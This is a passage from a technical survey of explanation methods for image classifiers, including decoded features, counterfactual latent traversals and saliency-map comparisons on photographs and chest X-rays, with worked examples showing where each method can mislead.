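The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where $m$ is 1 the photograph appears unchanged, and where it is 0 only the blur remains. Like a Grad-CAM map, the mask is a weighted sum of feature maps $A^k$. Instead of averaging gradients, Du and colleagues search for weights that let the visible part of the photograph reproduce the features of the whole:

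$$\min_{\omega\ge 0}\ \lVert E(\Phi(m))-E(x)\rVert^2+\gamma\sum_k\omega_k$$

For VGG-19, the method takes 512 feature maps on a 14 by 14 grid from the last convolutional layer, each with a starting weight of 0.1. At each step, it adds up the weighted maps, rescales the sum to between 0 and 1, enlarges it to image size and uses it as a mask to mix the two pictures. It then runs the classifier on the mixture as far as the last pooling layer, compares the features with the original's, adjusts the weights and resets any negative ones to zero. After ten steps, the mask covers the foreground objects, whatever their category.

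The second term is meant to leave only a few channels with a non-zero weight, but it does this less reliably than one would expect from the formula. Because the mask is rescaled, shrinking all the weights by the same factor lowers the penalty without changing the mask.

Another 70 steps make the mask specific to a category $c$. With $s_c$ for the probability the classifier gives to $c$, they minimize

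$$-s_c(\Phi(m))+\lambda\,s_c(\Phi(1-m))+\delta\sum_k\omega_k$$

This rewards a mask if the probability is high when only the marked region is sharp and low when only the rest of the picture is sharp. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the first mask covers both animals. The second separates them, even though VGG-19 gives "zebra" a probability of only 0.2 per cent. The first stage locates what the features retain. The second comes closer to showing what the classifier uses, because it alters the picture and measures the effect on the output.

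Most of the tests measure how well the maps locate objects. On ImageNet's validation set, a box drawn around the marked region missed the object in 38.2 per cent of photographs, compared with 48.1 per cent for class activation mapping, Grad-CAM's predecessor. A network trained on a whole dataset to produce masks did slightly better, at 36.9 per cent. The error depends heavily on the choice of layer, and rose to 54.0 per cent with feature maps from an earlier stage of VGG-19. On 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, the brightest point of the map fell on the right kind of object 54.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.0 per cent for Grad-CAM and 48.3 per cent for choosing the centre of the picture.

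These scores compare the map with boxes that people drew. If a classifier recognized boats by the water around them, a correct map would mark the water and lose points.

In one demonstration, VGG-19 labelled a photograph "trailer truck" with 95.8 per cent confidence, then mislabelled it "container ship" with 48.0 per cent confidence after an unnoticeable change to the pixels. The map for "trailer truck" still marked the truck, which Du and colleagues count as robustness. A user trying to understand the mistake would want the map for "container ship", but that map too could only uncover pixels of the photograph, and a person would see a truck in them. Copying pixels from the photograph prevents the method from inventing detail, but also from showing what the classifier mistook the region for.

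### ClaDec and its reference autoencoder

For that, a decoder has to work from the classifier's own features. Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, call their version ClaDec, for "classifier-decoder". The classifier up to a chosen layer serves as the encoder $E$, with fixed weights. The decoder's loss combines the pixel error of the reconstruction with the error the classifier makes on it:

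$$(1-\alpha)\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2+\alpha\,\ell(C(y),t),\qquad y=D(E(x))$$

With $\alpha=0$, this is the loss that Dosovitskiy and Brox used in 2015. With $\alpha=1$, only the classifier's error counts, as in the tuning of SegNet.

What Schneider and Vlachos add is a reference autoencoder that accompanies every explanation. It has the same architecture as ClaDec, but its encoder and decoder learn together to reproduce images, without labels. A user compares three pictures: the input $x$, ClaDec's reconstruction $y_C$ and the reference's reconstruction $y_R$. The logic amounts to a subtraction:

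$$x-y_C=(x-y_R)+(y_R-y_C)$$

The first bracket contains what this architecture loses even when its only task is to reproduce the image. Schneider and Vlachos attribute only the second bracket to the classifier. The architectures have to match because a network's size and layout also affect its reconstructions. For example, *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* compared vision encoders and found that those with a higher input resolution gave better reconstructions.

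Schneider and Vlachos tested ClaDec on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey images of clothing in ten categories. Both ClaDec and the reference lose the fine texture of handbags when they decode from the last layer, so the classifier isn't necessarily the cause. Only the reference keeps the bags' grey tones, and Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the classifier doesn't need exact tones. In ClaDec's reconstruction of a sandal that the classifier got wrong, the dark gaps between the straps have vanished by the third layer from the end, and the shoe looks like a sneaker. The reference still shows a sandal at that layer, and ClaDec preserves the gaps in a sandal that the classifier got right.

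The table gives the averages for three layers, counted from the output. For the last two columns, Schneider and Vlachos trained a new classifier on the reconstructions and measured its accuracy.

| Layer | Pixel error, ClaDec | Pixel error, reference | Accuracy, ClaDec | Accuracy, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 28.6 | 8.48 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Third from last | 4.56 | 3.63 | 0.877 | 0.863 |
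| Fifth from last | 1.93 | 1.87 | 0.878 | 0.875 |

ClaDec's pictures are further from the originals, but a new classifier learns more from them. Schneider and Vlachos take this as evidence of fidelity, the degree to which an explanation captures what the model does. The evidence is weak because the encoder had already learned from the labels. Suppose a decoder drew one stock picture for each class, such as the same bag for everything the classifier called a bag. A new classifier trained on those pictures could match the old one's accuracy, but the pictures would show nothing about how the old one reached its decisions.

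Giving the classifier's error more weight raised this accuracy from 0.882 to 0.903 but made the pictures unrecognizable, and the pixel error rose from 7.49 to 285.5. The 2020 paper apparently lists these results with the values of $\alpha$ reversed, because the total loss equals the pixel error in the row marked $\alpha=1$, while the formula makes them equal at $\alpha=0$. The longer version, *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022), prints the same results with the values swapped.

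The longer version also weakens the accuracy result. The 2020 paper gives figures only for a small network, VGG-5, on clothing. The longer version gives them for VGG-11 and ResNet-10, each on clothing, CIFAR-100 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. At the last layer, the reference beat ClaDec in four of these six combinations, and ClaDec stayed ahead only on digits. With VGG-11 on clothing, the new classifier reached 0.905 on ClaDec's pictures and 0.917 on the reference's. With ResNet-10 on CIFAR-100, it reached 0.389 on ClaDec's and 0.508 on the reference's. ClaDec mostly remained ahead at earlier layers, for example by 0.602 to 0.532 at ResNet-10's second-to-last layer on CIFAR-100.

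### A feature the classifier never read

Schneider and Vlachos motivate the reference with a linear model of two variables. Adding numbers to such a model shows where the subtraction can mislead. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a mean of zero and variances of 4 and 1. For pictures of shoes, $x_1$ could be how dark the shoe is and $x_2$ how far it reaches up the leg. The classifier reads only the height, so its latent representation is $z=x_2$. A linear decoder trained on squared error returns $x_2$ exactly, and its best guess for the darkness is

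$$\hat{x}_1=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_2)}\,z$$

If darkness and height are uncorrelated, the covariance is zero. The guess is then always zero, and the decoder recovers nothing of $x_1$.

Now suppose that most boots in the training set are dark and most low shoes pale, with a correlation of 0.8. The covariance is 0.8 × 2 × 1 = 1.6, so the guess is $1.6z$. Its variance is 1.6² × 1 = 2.56, so the decoder recovers 64 per cent of the variance of 4 in darkness, although the classifier never used darkness. Its reconstructions show dark boots because it has learned from the training set that most boots are dark.

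The reference autoencoder also stores a single number, but that number can be any combination of the variables. The best combination is the direction in which the data vary most. The table gives the percentage of each variable's variance that the two methods recover.

| Correlation | Classifier's features: $x_1$ | Classifier's features: $x_2$ | Reference: $x_1$ | Reference: $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
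| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 100 | 99 | 74 |

In the uncorrelated case, the reference preserves darkness and the classifier's features don't, so the comparison correctly rules out the bottleneck and the decoder as causes of the loss. With a correlation of 0.8, the comparison correctly shows that the classifier's features allow a worse reconstruction of darkness than one number could, but it doesn't show where the remaining 64 per cent came from. Both decoders learn the same correlations from the same pictures, and subtracting one reconstruction from the other doesn't remove them. A user who saw the right darkness in both reconstructions would probably conclude, wrongly, that the classifier had registered it.

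The decoder reconstructs an unusual input, a pale boot with $x_1=-2$ and $x_2=1$, as a dark boot with $x_1=1.6$. Changing the darkness while keeping the height fixed does not change the reconstruction. It is rarely possible to change one property this cleanly in a photograph, which is one reason why it takes separate experiments to find out whether a network uses what a decoder can recover.

In one CIFAR-100 example, Schneider and Vlachos decode a photograph of a Black girl from successive layers of a classifier that mislabels it. Between the fourth and third layers from the end, her fluffy hair changes to a style more common in the training data. Her skin then becomes lighter, and the last layer's reconstruction shows a white woman. They conclude from the change in hair that the classifier doesn't use less common looks to identify a person. The change in skin colour may not reflect anything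 in the classifier's features. If the features no longer determined skin colour, a decoder trained on pixel error would produce the average skin colour of the training pictures with similar features.

### An untrained encoder as a second reference

The reference autoencoder shows the best reconstruction an architecture can achieve, and an encoder with random weights shows how much of a picture survives without training. In the 2022 tests, the pixel error was 5.45 when the decoder worked from an untrained classifier, 6.61 after four passes through the training set and 6.08 after 64, while the reference stayed at about 3.3. Training on labels therefore made the pictures harder to recover than leaving the weights random. Schneider and Vlachos explain this by the known tendency of random projections to roughly preserve the distances between points. So if an object appears in a reconstruction,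 that by itself is no evidence that the classifier has learned to represent it.

How recoverability changes during training is less clear. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) derives the opposite order, in which the reconstruction loss first falls and then rises. The 2022 measurements, taken after 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64 passes, could have missed a fall during the first pass.

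Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, use both kinds of reference on nine ImageNet classifiers. They object that reconstructing a whole image mixes the effects of all the layers in between with what the decoder has learned about natural pictures, so they measure how much of the variance in a layer's own input patches a decoder can recover from that layer's output. In most experiments the decoder is linear. Encoders trained for reconstruction did best at nearly every layer. Whether the classifier's own weights preserved more than random ones depended on the architecture. Working on one layer at a time excludes the influence of the others, but it doesn't remove correlations within a patch. The guess $1.6z$ is linear, so by this measure 64 per cent of the variance in darkness would still count as recoverable from the shoe classifier's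 output.

### ClaDec against Grad-CAM, and with people

Schneider and Vlachos's 2022 paper also compares decoded images with saliency maps. They covered part of each picture with a grey square in one of 16 positions. Grad-CAM's relevance score for a position was the sum of the map's values inside the square. ClaDec's score was how much the reconstruction inside the square changed after they covered that part of the picture. A good score should identify one position where covering the picture reduces the classifier's accuracy and another where it has little effect.

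With VGG-11 on clothing, covering the position that ClaDec rated most relevant left an accuracy of 78.3 per cent, and covering the least relevant left 90.7 per cent. Covering either of Grad-CAM's positions left 85.9 per cent, because the network's last layer has no spatial extent, which makes the enlarged map uniform and the choice of position random. ResNet-10 keeps a 4 by 4 grid until just before its last layer, and with this network on CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM separated the positions better than ClaDec at all three layers tested, by 15.2 points against 14.3 at the last layer and by 10.5 against 0.4 at the third from last. ClaDec's advantage is therefore largest where Grad-CAM's map has no spatial detail. ClaDec's score is flawed at early layers, because the reconstruction reproduces the grey square. Grey differs more from a white background than from a dark object, so the empty background scored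 as most relevant in pictures of a mouse and a woman.

Schneider and Vlachos then asked 59 people, most of whom knew nothing about deep learning, to compare images of clothing with ClaDec's reconstructions. Of the 295 written answers, 66 per cent mentioned overall shape, 29 per cent colour or grey tone and 24 per cent pattern or texture. The instructions had named shape, texture and grey tone, which may have prompted some of these answers. Schneider and Vlachos judged 2 per cent of the answers to be wrong. One participant wrote that the shape had survived but the pattern and the zip had gone, which turned a sweater into a shirt. The participants did not see the reference's reconstructions, which looked much like the originals in this case. They were asked to describe differences and similarities between two pictures, not to predict the classifier's label.

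## 2018 to 2025: moving through a generative model's latent space and watching the classifier

A decoder reconstructs whatever it can from a classifier's features, including details that have no effect on the label. Changing the photograph and running the classifier again can show which details do have an effect. If a saliency map for "cat" marks the ears, the "cat" score should fall when the ears become rounder and hardly change when only the carpet is altered. Latent traversal automates such changes with a separate generative model. Software encodes the photograph in the model's latent space, changes the encoded numbers in small steps and decodes each step into a new picture, which the classifier then scores. A picture altered to change the score is called a counterfactual image.

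Such pictures can also show what kind of change matters. Location alone may not reveal this when the evidence lies in a texture, as *GANterfactual* points out.

### Why the steps go through a latent space

Following the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels would be simpler, but the resulting pictures rarely show anything recognizable. In *Clarity*, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) tried this on MNIST's handwritten digits, with a classifier they had hardened against manipulated inputs. They adjusted the pixels of a 5 to raise the probability of "1". Many of their dozens of attempts produced no convincing picture, and the example they print is noisy and doesn't resemble any digit.

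A generative model limits the search to images it can generate. Joshi and colleagues searched this way in 2018, repeatedly changing an image's latent representation until the classifier's label changed. This produces better images, but they can still be misleading. Using REVISE, a 2019 method of this kind, Theobald and colleagues turned one digit into an arbitrary symbol that the classifier labelled "1" with at least 99 per cent probability.

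They attribute this to how the two networks handle pictures that lie between classes. The training data contain almost no such pictures, so the classifier's boundary can fall anywhere among them, and the generative model compresses them into thin layers of its latent space. A small step can therefore cross a whole layer and push the probability of the new class close to 1 before the picture resembles that class. Averaging over 50 classifiers made little difference.

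Theobald and colleagues got smoother results by training a classifier in the latent space. *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals* (2023) builds the explanation into the model by computing each prediction from a counterfactual map. Neither approach helps someone check the saliency map of an existing classifier, because that requires a method that leaves the classifier unchanged.

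### Latent shift, step by step

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, describe such a method for chest X-rays. They train a plain autoencoder on X-rays without involving any classifier. Its encoder $E$ and decoder $D$ define the latent space, and $f$ is the score of an existing classifier for one disease:

$$z=E(x),\qquad g=\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z},\qquad x'_\lambda=D(z+\lambda g)$$

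1. The encoder turns the X-ray $x$ into its latent representation $z$.
2. The decoder turns $z$ back into an image, and the classifier scores it. A backward pass through the classifier and then the decoder gives $g$, the gradient of the score with respect to every number in $z$.
3. The software moves $z$ along $g$ in both directions. Positive values of $\lambda$ raise the score and negative values lower it. A search finds the values at which the score has fallen by 30 per cent and risen by 5 per cent.
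4. The decoder draws a frame for each of a series of values in that range, and the software joins the frames into a short looping video.
5. For each pixel $i$, the software takes the largest absolute difference between any frame and the unshifted reconstruction:

$$M_i=\max_\lambda\,\lvert D(z+\lambda g)_i-D(z)_i\rvert$$

The result $M$ is an image-sized map that one can compare with a saliency map. The range of $\lambda$ is lopsided because Cohen and colleagues found that diseases are clearest when the video removes them. Since the method computes $g$ only once, the latent codes of all the frames lie on a straight line.

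The size of $z$ affects the explanation. Cohen and colleagues chose a $z$ of 4,608 numbers. The changes were spotty and did not clearly alter the disease when $z$ was much larger, and the autoencoder lost small features such as the ribs when $z$ was too small.

Even at the chosen size, the autoencoder loses information that the classifier uses. Passing X-rays through it without any shift lowered the scores by an average of 0.12 when the disease was present and 0.04 when it was absent. For one of the three classifiers tested, the mean score for effusion (fluid around the lungs) fell from 0.54 to 0.32 on X-rays that showed it. The features that raised the score on the original X-rays are weaker or missing in the frames, so the traversal may fail to mark them, even where a saliency map of the original could mark them correctly.

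### Overlap with experts' outlines

Cohen and colleagues compared their maps with three saliency methods that compute gradients back to the pixels: input gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. They did not include Grad-CAM. As a reference, they used boxes and outlines that experts had drawn around each disease. They kept as many of the brightest pixels from each map as the expert's box or outline contained, then calculated the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by both regions divided by the total area they cover. Because the two regions are the same size, an IoU of 0.33 means that about half of the kept pixels lie inside the expert's marked region.

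The table gives the average IoU over 80 X-rays per disease for one of the classifiers. The AUC in the second column is the probability that the classifier scores a random X-ray with the disease higher than a random one without it.

| Disease | AUC | Input gradients | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Latent shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
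| Effusion | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Lung opacity | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Mass | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Across all three classifiers, latent shift had the highest IoU in 6 of 14 combinations of classifier and disease. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between X-rays, so by this measure latent shift locates disease about as well as the gradient methods.

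But these outlines, like the boxes that people drew around objects in photographs, may not enclose the evidence the classifier uses. For pneumothorax, the classifier does reasonably well, yet every map almost completely misses the outlined area. A radiologist who later looked at the explanations suspected that the classifier was responding to the chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. If so, an accurate map would miss the outline. Cohen and colleagues also consider that the outlines may be wrong. Oddly, autoencoders with a larger $z$ also had a higher IoU, although their videos looked worse.

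They also ran the randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues, which replaces the classifier's weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that explains the classifier should soon stop resembling the original. On 40 X-rays, the latent shift map changed fastest, while guided backpropagation gave similar maps even after a large part of the network had become random. The latent shift map therefore depends on what the classifier has learned, but the test can't show whether the classifier uses the marked pixels.

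### Two radiologists and 240 X-rays

In the same paper, two radiologists with 2 and 12 years of experience judged 240 X-rays, 40 for each of the six diseases. The classifier had predicted the disease in all of them, but half of these predictions were wrong. The radiologists saw every X-ray twice, once with the three gradient maps side by side and once with the latent shift map and video. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the prediction and whether the classifier was using the correct feature.

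With latent shift, the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions rose slightly, by an average of 0.15 points (p = 0.01). Their confidence in wrong predictions should have fallen, but it rose by a statistically insignificant 0.04 points (p = 0.57). The videos did not help them catch errors, which is where an explanation would be most useful. Cohen and colleagues see a risk of overconfidence in these results, though they add that some of the labels may have been wrong.

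The results varied by disease. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same study, reports the largest benefit for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small implanted device through which patients receive drugs, for a mass. In the video the port shrank as the score fell, so a radiologist could see that the classifier had not found a mass. A saliency map could have marked the same spot, but the radiologist would have had to guess what the mark meant.

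Two people gave these ratings, and one has the same initials as Evan Zucker, a co-author of the 2021 paper. They could see which method they were rating. Both preferred latent shift, and one remarked that the classifier often seemed to focus on the boundaries of an abnormality instead of the abnormality itself. The method may cause this. When a decoder shrinks a heart, the middle stays the same shade of grey and only the pixels along the edge change. The map then marks the edge, even if the classifier responded to the whole heart.

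### Generators that learn from the classifier

An autoencoder trained on its own may discard details that matter only to the classifier, so several groups included the classifier in the generator's training. Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, did this for two-class classifiers. They divide the classifier's probability range into equal bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1. The generator receives the encoded picture and a bin number, and is trained to redraw the picture so that the classifier's probability falls into that bin. Running through all the bins gives a series of pictures that leads from one class to the other.

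The training loss has four parts. The first uses a discriminator to penalize unrealistic pictures, and the second penalizes any gap between the requested probability and the classifier's output. The third compares the picture with its reconstruction when the bin stays the same. The fourth discourages changes that the generator can't undo by comparing the original with the picture produced by moving to another bin and back.

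Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, wanted to change one property at a time. Their system, StylEx, builds on StyleGAN2, a generator whose layers are controlled by a long list of "style" numbers. A single style number often controls a single visible property. StylEx trains an encoder along with the generator and gives the generator the classifier's output as an extra input. It also adds a loss that is zero only if the classifier gives the reconstruction the same probabilities as the original.

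After training, the system searches for the style numbers that most affect the classifier's score for a chosen class. It takes pictures outside that class, shifts each style number up and down, and records how the score changes. It keeps the style number with the largest average effect, sets aside the pictures where that shift changed the score enough, and repeats the search on the rest. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the top style numbers included ones that controlled whether the mouth was open, the shape of the eyes, and whether the ears were pointed or dropped.

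Lang and colleagues then measured how often changing up to ten style numbers flips the classifier's decision on 1,000 pictures. Including the classifier in the generator's training matters most when the evidence is small and subtle. For retinal disease, the changes flipped 100 per cent of decisions with the classifier included and none without it, because the generator trained without it drew only healthy retinas. For diseased leaves, the figures were 91.2 and 58.2 per cent. For the perceived age of faces, they were 93.9 and 93.0 per cent.

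Training with the classifier also carries the same risk as the tuned autoencoders of 2018, which is that a generator trained to reproduce a classifier's output may learn to draw whatever triggers that output. In the retina and leaf images, the top properties matched known signs of disease, which is evidence against this.

The risk is harder to rule out in *Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Traversal* (Dravid and Katsaggelos, 2021). They trained a generator of chest X-rays with feedback from a fixed COVID-19 classifier that was about 75 per cent accurate. The generator takes two latent vectors, $z_1$ for the structure of the lungs and $z_2$ for signs of the disease, and $z_2$ is all zeros for healthy lungs. To explain a real X-ray, they searched for the two vectors that best reproduced both the image and the classifier's output. They then kept $z_1$ fixed and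 increased $z_2$ from zero in steps, and the probability of COVID-19 rose steadily.

Dravid and Katsaggelos also generated 1,000 sets of four X-rays, each set showing the same lungs once without the disease and three times with it. The classifier's label matched the intended class for 91.15 per cent of the images. They compare this with 50 per cent for random guessing, but three quarters of the images were meant to be positive, so a classifier that always answered "positive" would have scored 75 per cent. The generator was also trained to produce images that this classifier labels as intended, so the match rate partly measures how well it learned to do that. It is not evidence that the generated signs of disease look like those in real patients.

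The four methods differ in their training and in how their creators compared them with saliency maps.

| Method | Classifier used in training the generator? | Comparison with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Latent shift | No | IoU of each map with experts' outlines; ratings by two radiologists |
| Progressive exaggeration | Yes | Map built from the two end pictures of a series, compared with other methods' maps |
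| StylEx | Yes | Example shown beside Grad-CAM, without a score |
| GAN traversal of X-rays | Yes | Difference between first and last frame shown beside Grad-CAM, without a score |

The traversal gives finer detail than Grad-CAM, as Dravid and Katsaggelos conclude from their figure, but finer detail doesn't make a map more accurate. Researchers are still developing counterfactual generators for medical images, for instance in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026). Whether the generated images can serve as a standard for saliency maps depends on what else changes along with the evidence.

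### Two pixels that change together

Consider pictures with two pixels, $a$ and $b$. In every training picture, $b$ is 0.8 times $a$, so an autoencoder can reproduce both from a single latent number $z$. The classifier's score $s$ depends only on $a$:

$$a=z,\qquad b=0.8z,\qquad s=2a$$

The gradient of the score is 2 for pixel $a$ and 0 for pixel $b$, so a gradient-based saliency map correctly marks only $a$.

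The gradient of the score with respect to $z$ is 2, so latent shift moves a picture with $z=1$ to $z=1.5$ when $\lambda=0.25$ and to $z=0.5$ when $\lambda=-0.25$.

| $\lambda$ | $a$ | $b$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3 |

The largest differences from the middle frame are 0.5 for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$. The classifier does not use $b$, but a user who trusted this map would conclude that the saliency map had missed a pixel almost as important as the one it marked.

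Adding more frames would not help. A different classifier that ignores $a$ and computes $2.5b$ also gives 2.5 × 0.8$z$ = $2z$. The traversal therefore produces the same frames, scores and map for both classifiers, although they use none of the same pixels. The cause is a correlation in the training data, as with the dark boots in the shoe example, and not an error in the autoencoder, which reproduces every training picture perfectly.

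The problem affects a common use of traversals. *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* describes gradually turning a normal X-ray into an abnormal one to see whether the classifier relies on a shortcut, such as a change in the background. If the background changes, the classifier may be using it. But if sicker patients had their X-rays taken on different equipment, the decoder may change the background only because it usually changes with the disease.

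### Separating the changes

One reply is to use a latent space whose directions each control a single property. With one latent number for $a$ and another for $b$, the score's gradient along the number for $b$ would be zero, and the traversal would leave $b$ unchanged. StylEx relies on this when it shifts one style number at a time. In *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) did the same with a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier, on handwritten digits with added noise and blur. They ranked the style numbers by their average effect on the correct class's score. Of the top ten, three added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid part of it and one made it fainter.

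This only works if the properties vary separately in the training data. If $b$ is 0.8 times $a$ in every picture, a second latent number would add no information. Editing the classifier's own features instead of a generative model's latent space has the same problem, because a decoder still has to produce the image.

Training the generator with the classifier prevents the generator from leaving out evidence, as the retina results show, but it doesn't stop the generator from changing other things as well. In the two-pixel case, a loss that compares the classifier's scores before and after decoding is already zero because the decoder draws $a$ correctly, and it doesn't penalize changes to $b$.

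The most direct reply is to test each change alone. Copying only the new value of $a$ into the middle frame gives $a=1.5$ and $b=0.8$, and the score rises to 3. Copying only the new value of $b$ gives $a=1$ and $b=1.2$, and the score stays at 2. The classifier that computes $2.5b$ gives the reverse result, so this test distinguishes two classifiers that the traversal could not. With an X-ray, one would paste the changed regions into the reconstruction one at a time, but a pasted region may leave a visible seam, and the classifier may react to it. The changes also need testing together, because a classifier that responds only if both pixels exceed 1.1 would show no change in either single test.

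A generator can also separate properties too strictly. Researchers often prefer counterfactual images that change as few attributes as possible. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) argues that a method that edits only the main feature would score well by that standard but hide the correlations that users want to discover. If the classifier did use $b$, an image that left $b$ unchanged would be misleading. The paper instead proposes a measure based on correlations between changes in different attributes.

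### A black square that the map left out

When a traversal and a saliency map disagree, the saliency map may also be the one at fault. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, found a case in which they knew the right answer. Their method has no classifier. It starts from a generative model of faces with a latent space of 400 dimensions and derives a direction for a concept such as "smiling". This concept vector $z_c$ is the average latent representation of pictures with the attribute minus the average of those without it. The concept score of a picture is the dot product of its latent representation with that vector, and the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel $p_{ij}$ gives the map:

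$$S=z_c\cdot E(x),\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{\partial S}{\partial p_{ij}}$$

Brocki and Chung pasted blue squares into some of the faces and black squares into others. For each colour, they calculated the scores of 20,000 pictures, half of them with a square. The scores with and without a square differed clearly for both colours. The map marked the blue square but only parts of the black square's edges, even though the score depended on both. Brocki and Chung attribute this error to how the gradient methods handle very dark regions. Deleting the black square and recomputing the score would have revealed the error.

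The concept vectors also have the two-pixel problem. Brocki and Chung note that "heavy makeup" and "wearing lipstick" are intertwined in the latent space because the same faces tend to have both, so they concentrated on attributes that seemed well separated.

### Scoring one classifier's counterfactuals with another

How far a decoder mixes such attributes is something one can measure with additional classifiers. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, use latent shift to lower the score of a base classifier $f_b$ and then run a second classifier $f_1$ on the same pictures. They report the relative change:

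$$\frac{\Delta f_1}{\Delta f_b},\qquad \Delta f=f(x'_\lambda)-f(x'_0)$$

Here $x'_0$ is the unshifted reconstruction and $x'_\lambda$ is the shifted one, so $\Delta f$ is the change in a classifier's score between them. A value of 1 means both classifiers' scores changed by the same amount, and 0 means the second classifier's score did not change. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari interpret a high value as a sign that the two classifiers use the same features.

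They tested this by building a biased classifier, adding 0.3 times the score for "arched eyebrows" to the score for "smiling". In one photograph, the relative change for "arched eyebrows" was 0.01 with the original smile classifier and 0.97 with the biased one, and the eyebrows visibly changed. The method found the planted bias, but the eyebrow score accounted for about 29 per cent of the fall in the biased score (0.3 × 0.97), not 97 per cent, because it is multiplied by 0.3 in the sum.

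A high relative change doesn't prove that two classifiers use the same features, either. In the two-pixel case, if the second classifier computes $b$, its score rises by 0.4 when $z$ goes from 1 to 1.5, while the base score rises by 1. The relative change is 0.4, although the two classifiers use different pixels.

The results for real faces suggest that the decoder kept at least some attributes apart. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari averaged their results over 400 pictures per attribute, using an autoencoder trained separately from the classifiers. "Male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated in the training labels and in the classifiers' predictions, but their relative change was low. If the decoder had reproduced the correlations in its data, the nose would have changed too. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are only weakly correlated in the labels but had a high relative change, and the researchers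 conclude that the classifier introduced this link. Saliency maps could not have shown this link as clearly. In one of the researchers' examples, the maps for overlapping attributes all centre on the nose, so the location doesn't show which property of the face each classifier uses.

The measure also changes when researchers try to remove a bias. In the Waterbirds dataset, water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. The average relative change between an ordinary bird classifier and one that recognizes water was 0.35. It fell to 0.25 after training with GroupDRO, a method that minimizes the error on the worst-performing group of pictures, and the AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.92. With another method, Just Train Twice, the relative change was 0.42 and the AUC was 0.65.

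The order of the three classifiers is more reliable than the values. The autoencoder was trained on a broad collection of photographs, and Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari report that it had difficulty altering features of birds. An autoencoder that modeled birds better might give different values for all three classifiers.

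## 2021: Perception Visualization joins a saliency map to a decoded image

The pictures in a latent traversal come from a separate generative model and share its weaknesses, such as the trouble one autoencoder had with birds. Perception Visualization, which Giulivi and colleagues presented at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2021, instead decodes images from the classifier's own features. They designed it for data scientists who review the photographs a classifier got wrong to learn what to fix. For each photograph, the method produces one decoded image that fades to white wherever the saliency map is low.

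### A fixed classifier and a new decoder

Giulivi and colleagues adapted a pretrained ResNet-50 to PASCAL VOC, a dataset of photographs that can each have several of 20 labels. They used the network up to and including its last convolutional layer as the encoder. The latent representation is therefore a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. The encoder's weights stay fixed, so the explanation doesn't change the classifier's predictions.

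The decoder is a convolutional network that enlarges the grid step by step to 224 by 224 pixels. It is trained on PASCAL VOC, the same dataset as the classifier, and its only input is the latent representation. Giulivi and colleagues deliberately left out skip connections, which link early layers of an encoder directly to late layers of a decoder. Skip connections make reconstructions sharper, but a detail such as a whisker could then come from the first layer, which retains almost everything in the photograph, instead of the latent representation. The pooling indices in SegNet, the autoencoder that Palacio and colleagues tuned, caused this kind of leak.

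Even without skip connections, the decoder receives 100,352 numbers, two thirds as many as the 150,528 colour values it produces. Many of those numbers are zero for any given photograph, though.

### Three terms in the loss

For a photograph $x$ with latent representation $E(x)$ and reconstruction $y=D(E(x))$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=0.2\,\lVert y-x\rVert^2-0.4\sum_{c\in\{R,G,B\}}\mathrm{SSIM}(x_c,y_c)+0.4\,\lVert E(y)-E(x)\rVert^2$$

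The first term is the usual pixel error. On its own, it produces the blurred averages of the 2015 decoder.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two pictures window by window. Giulivi and colleagues added it because it agrees better than pixel error with people's judgements of image quality. Its standard form for one window is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

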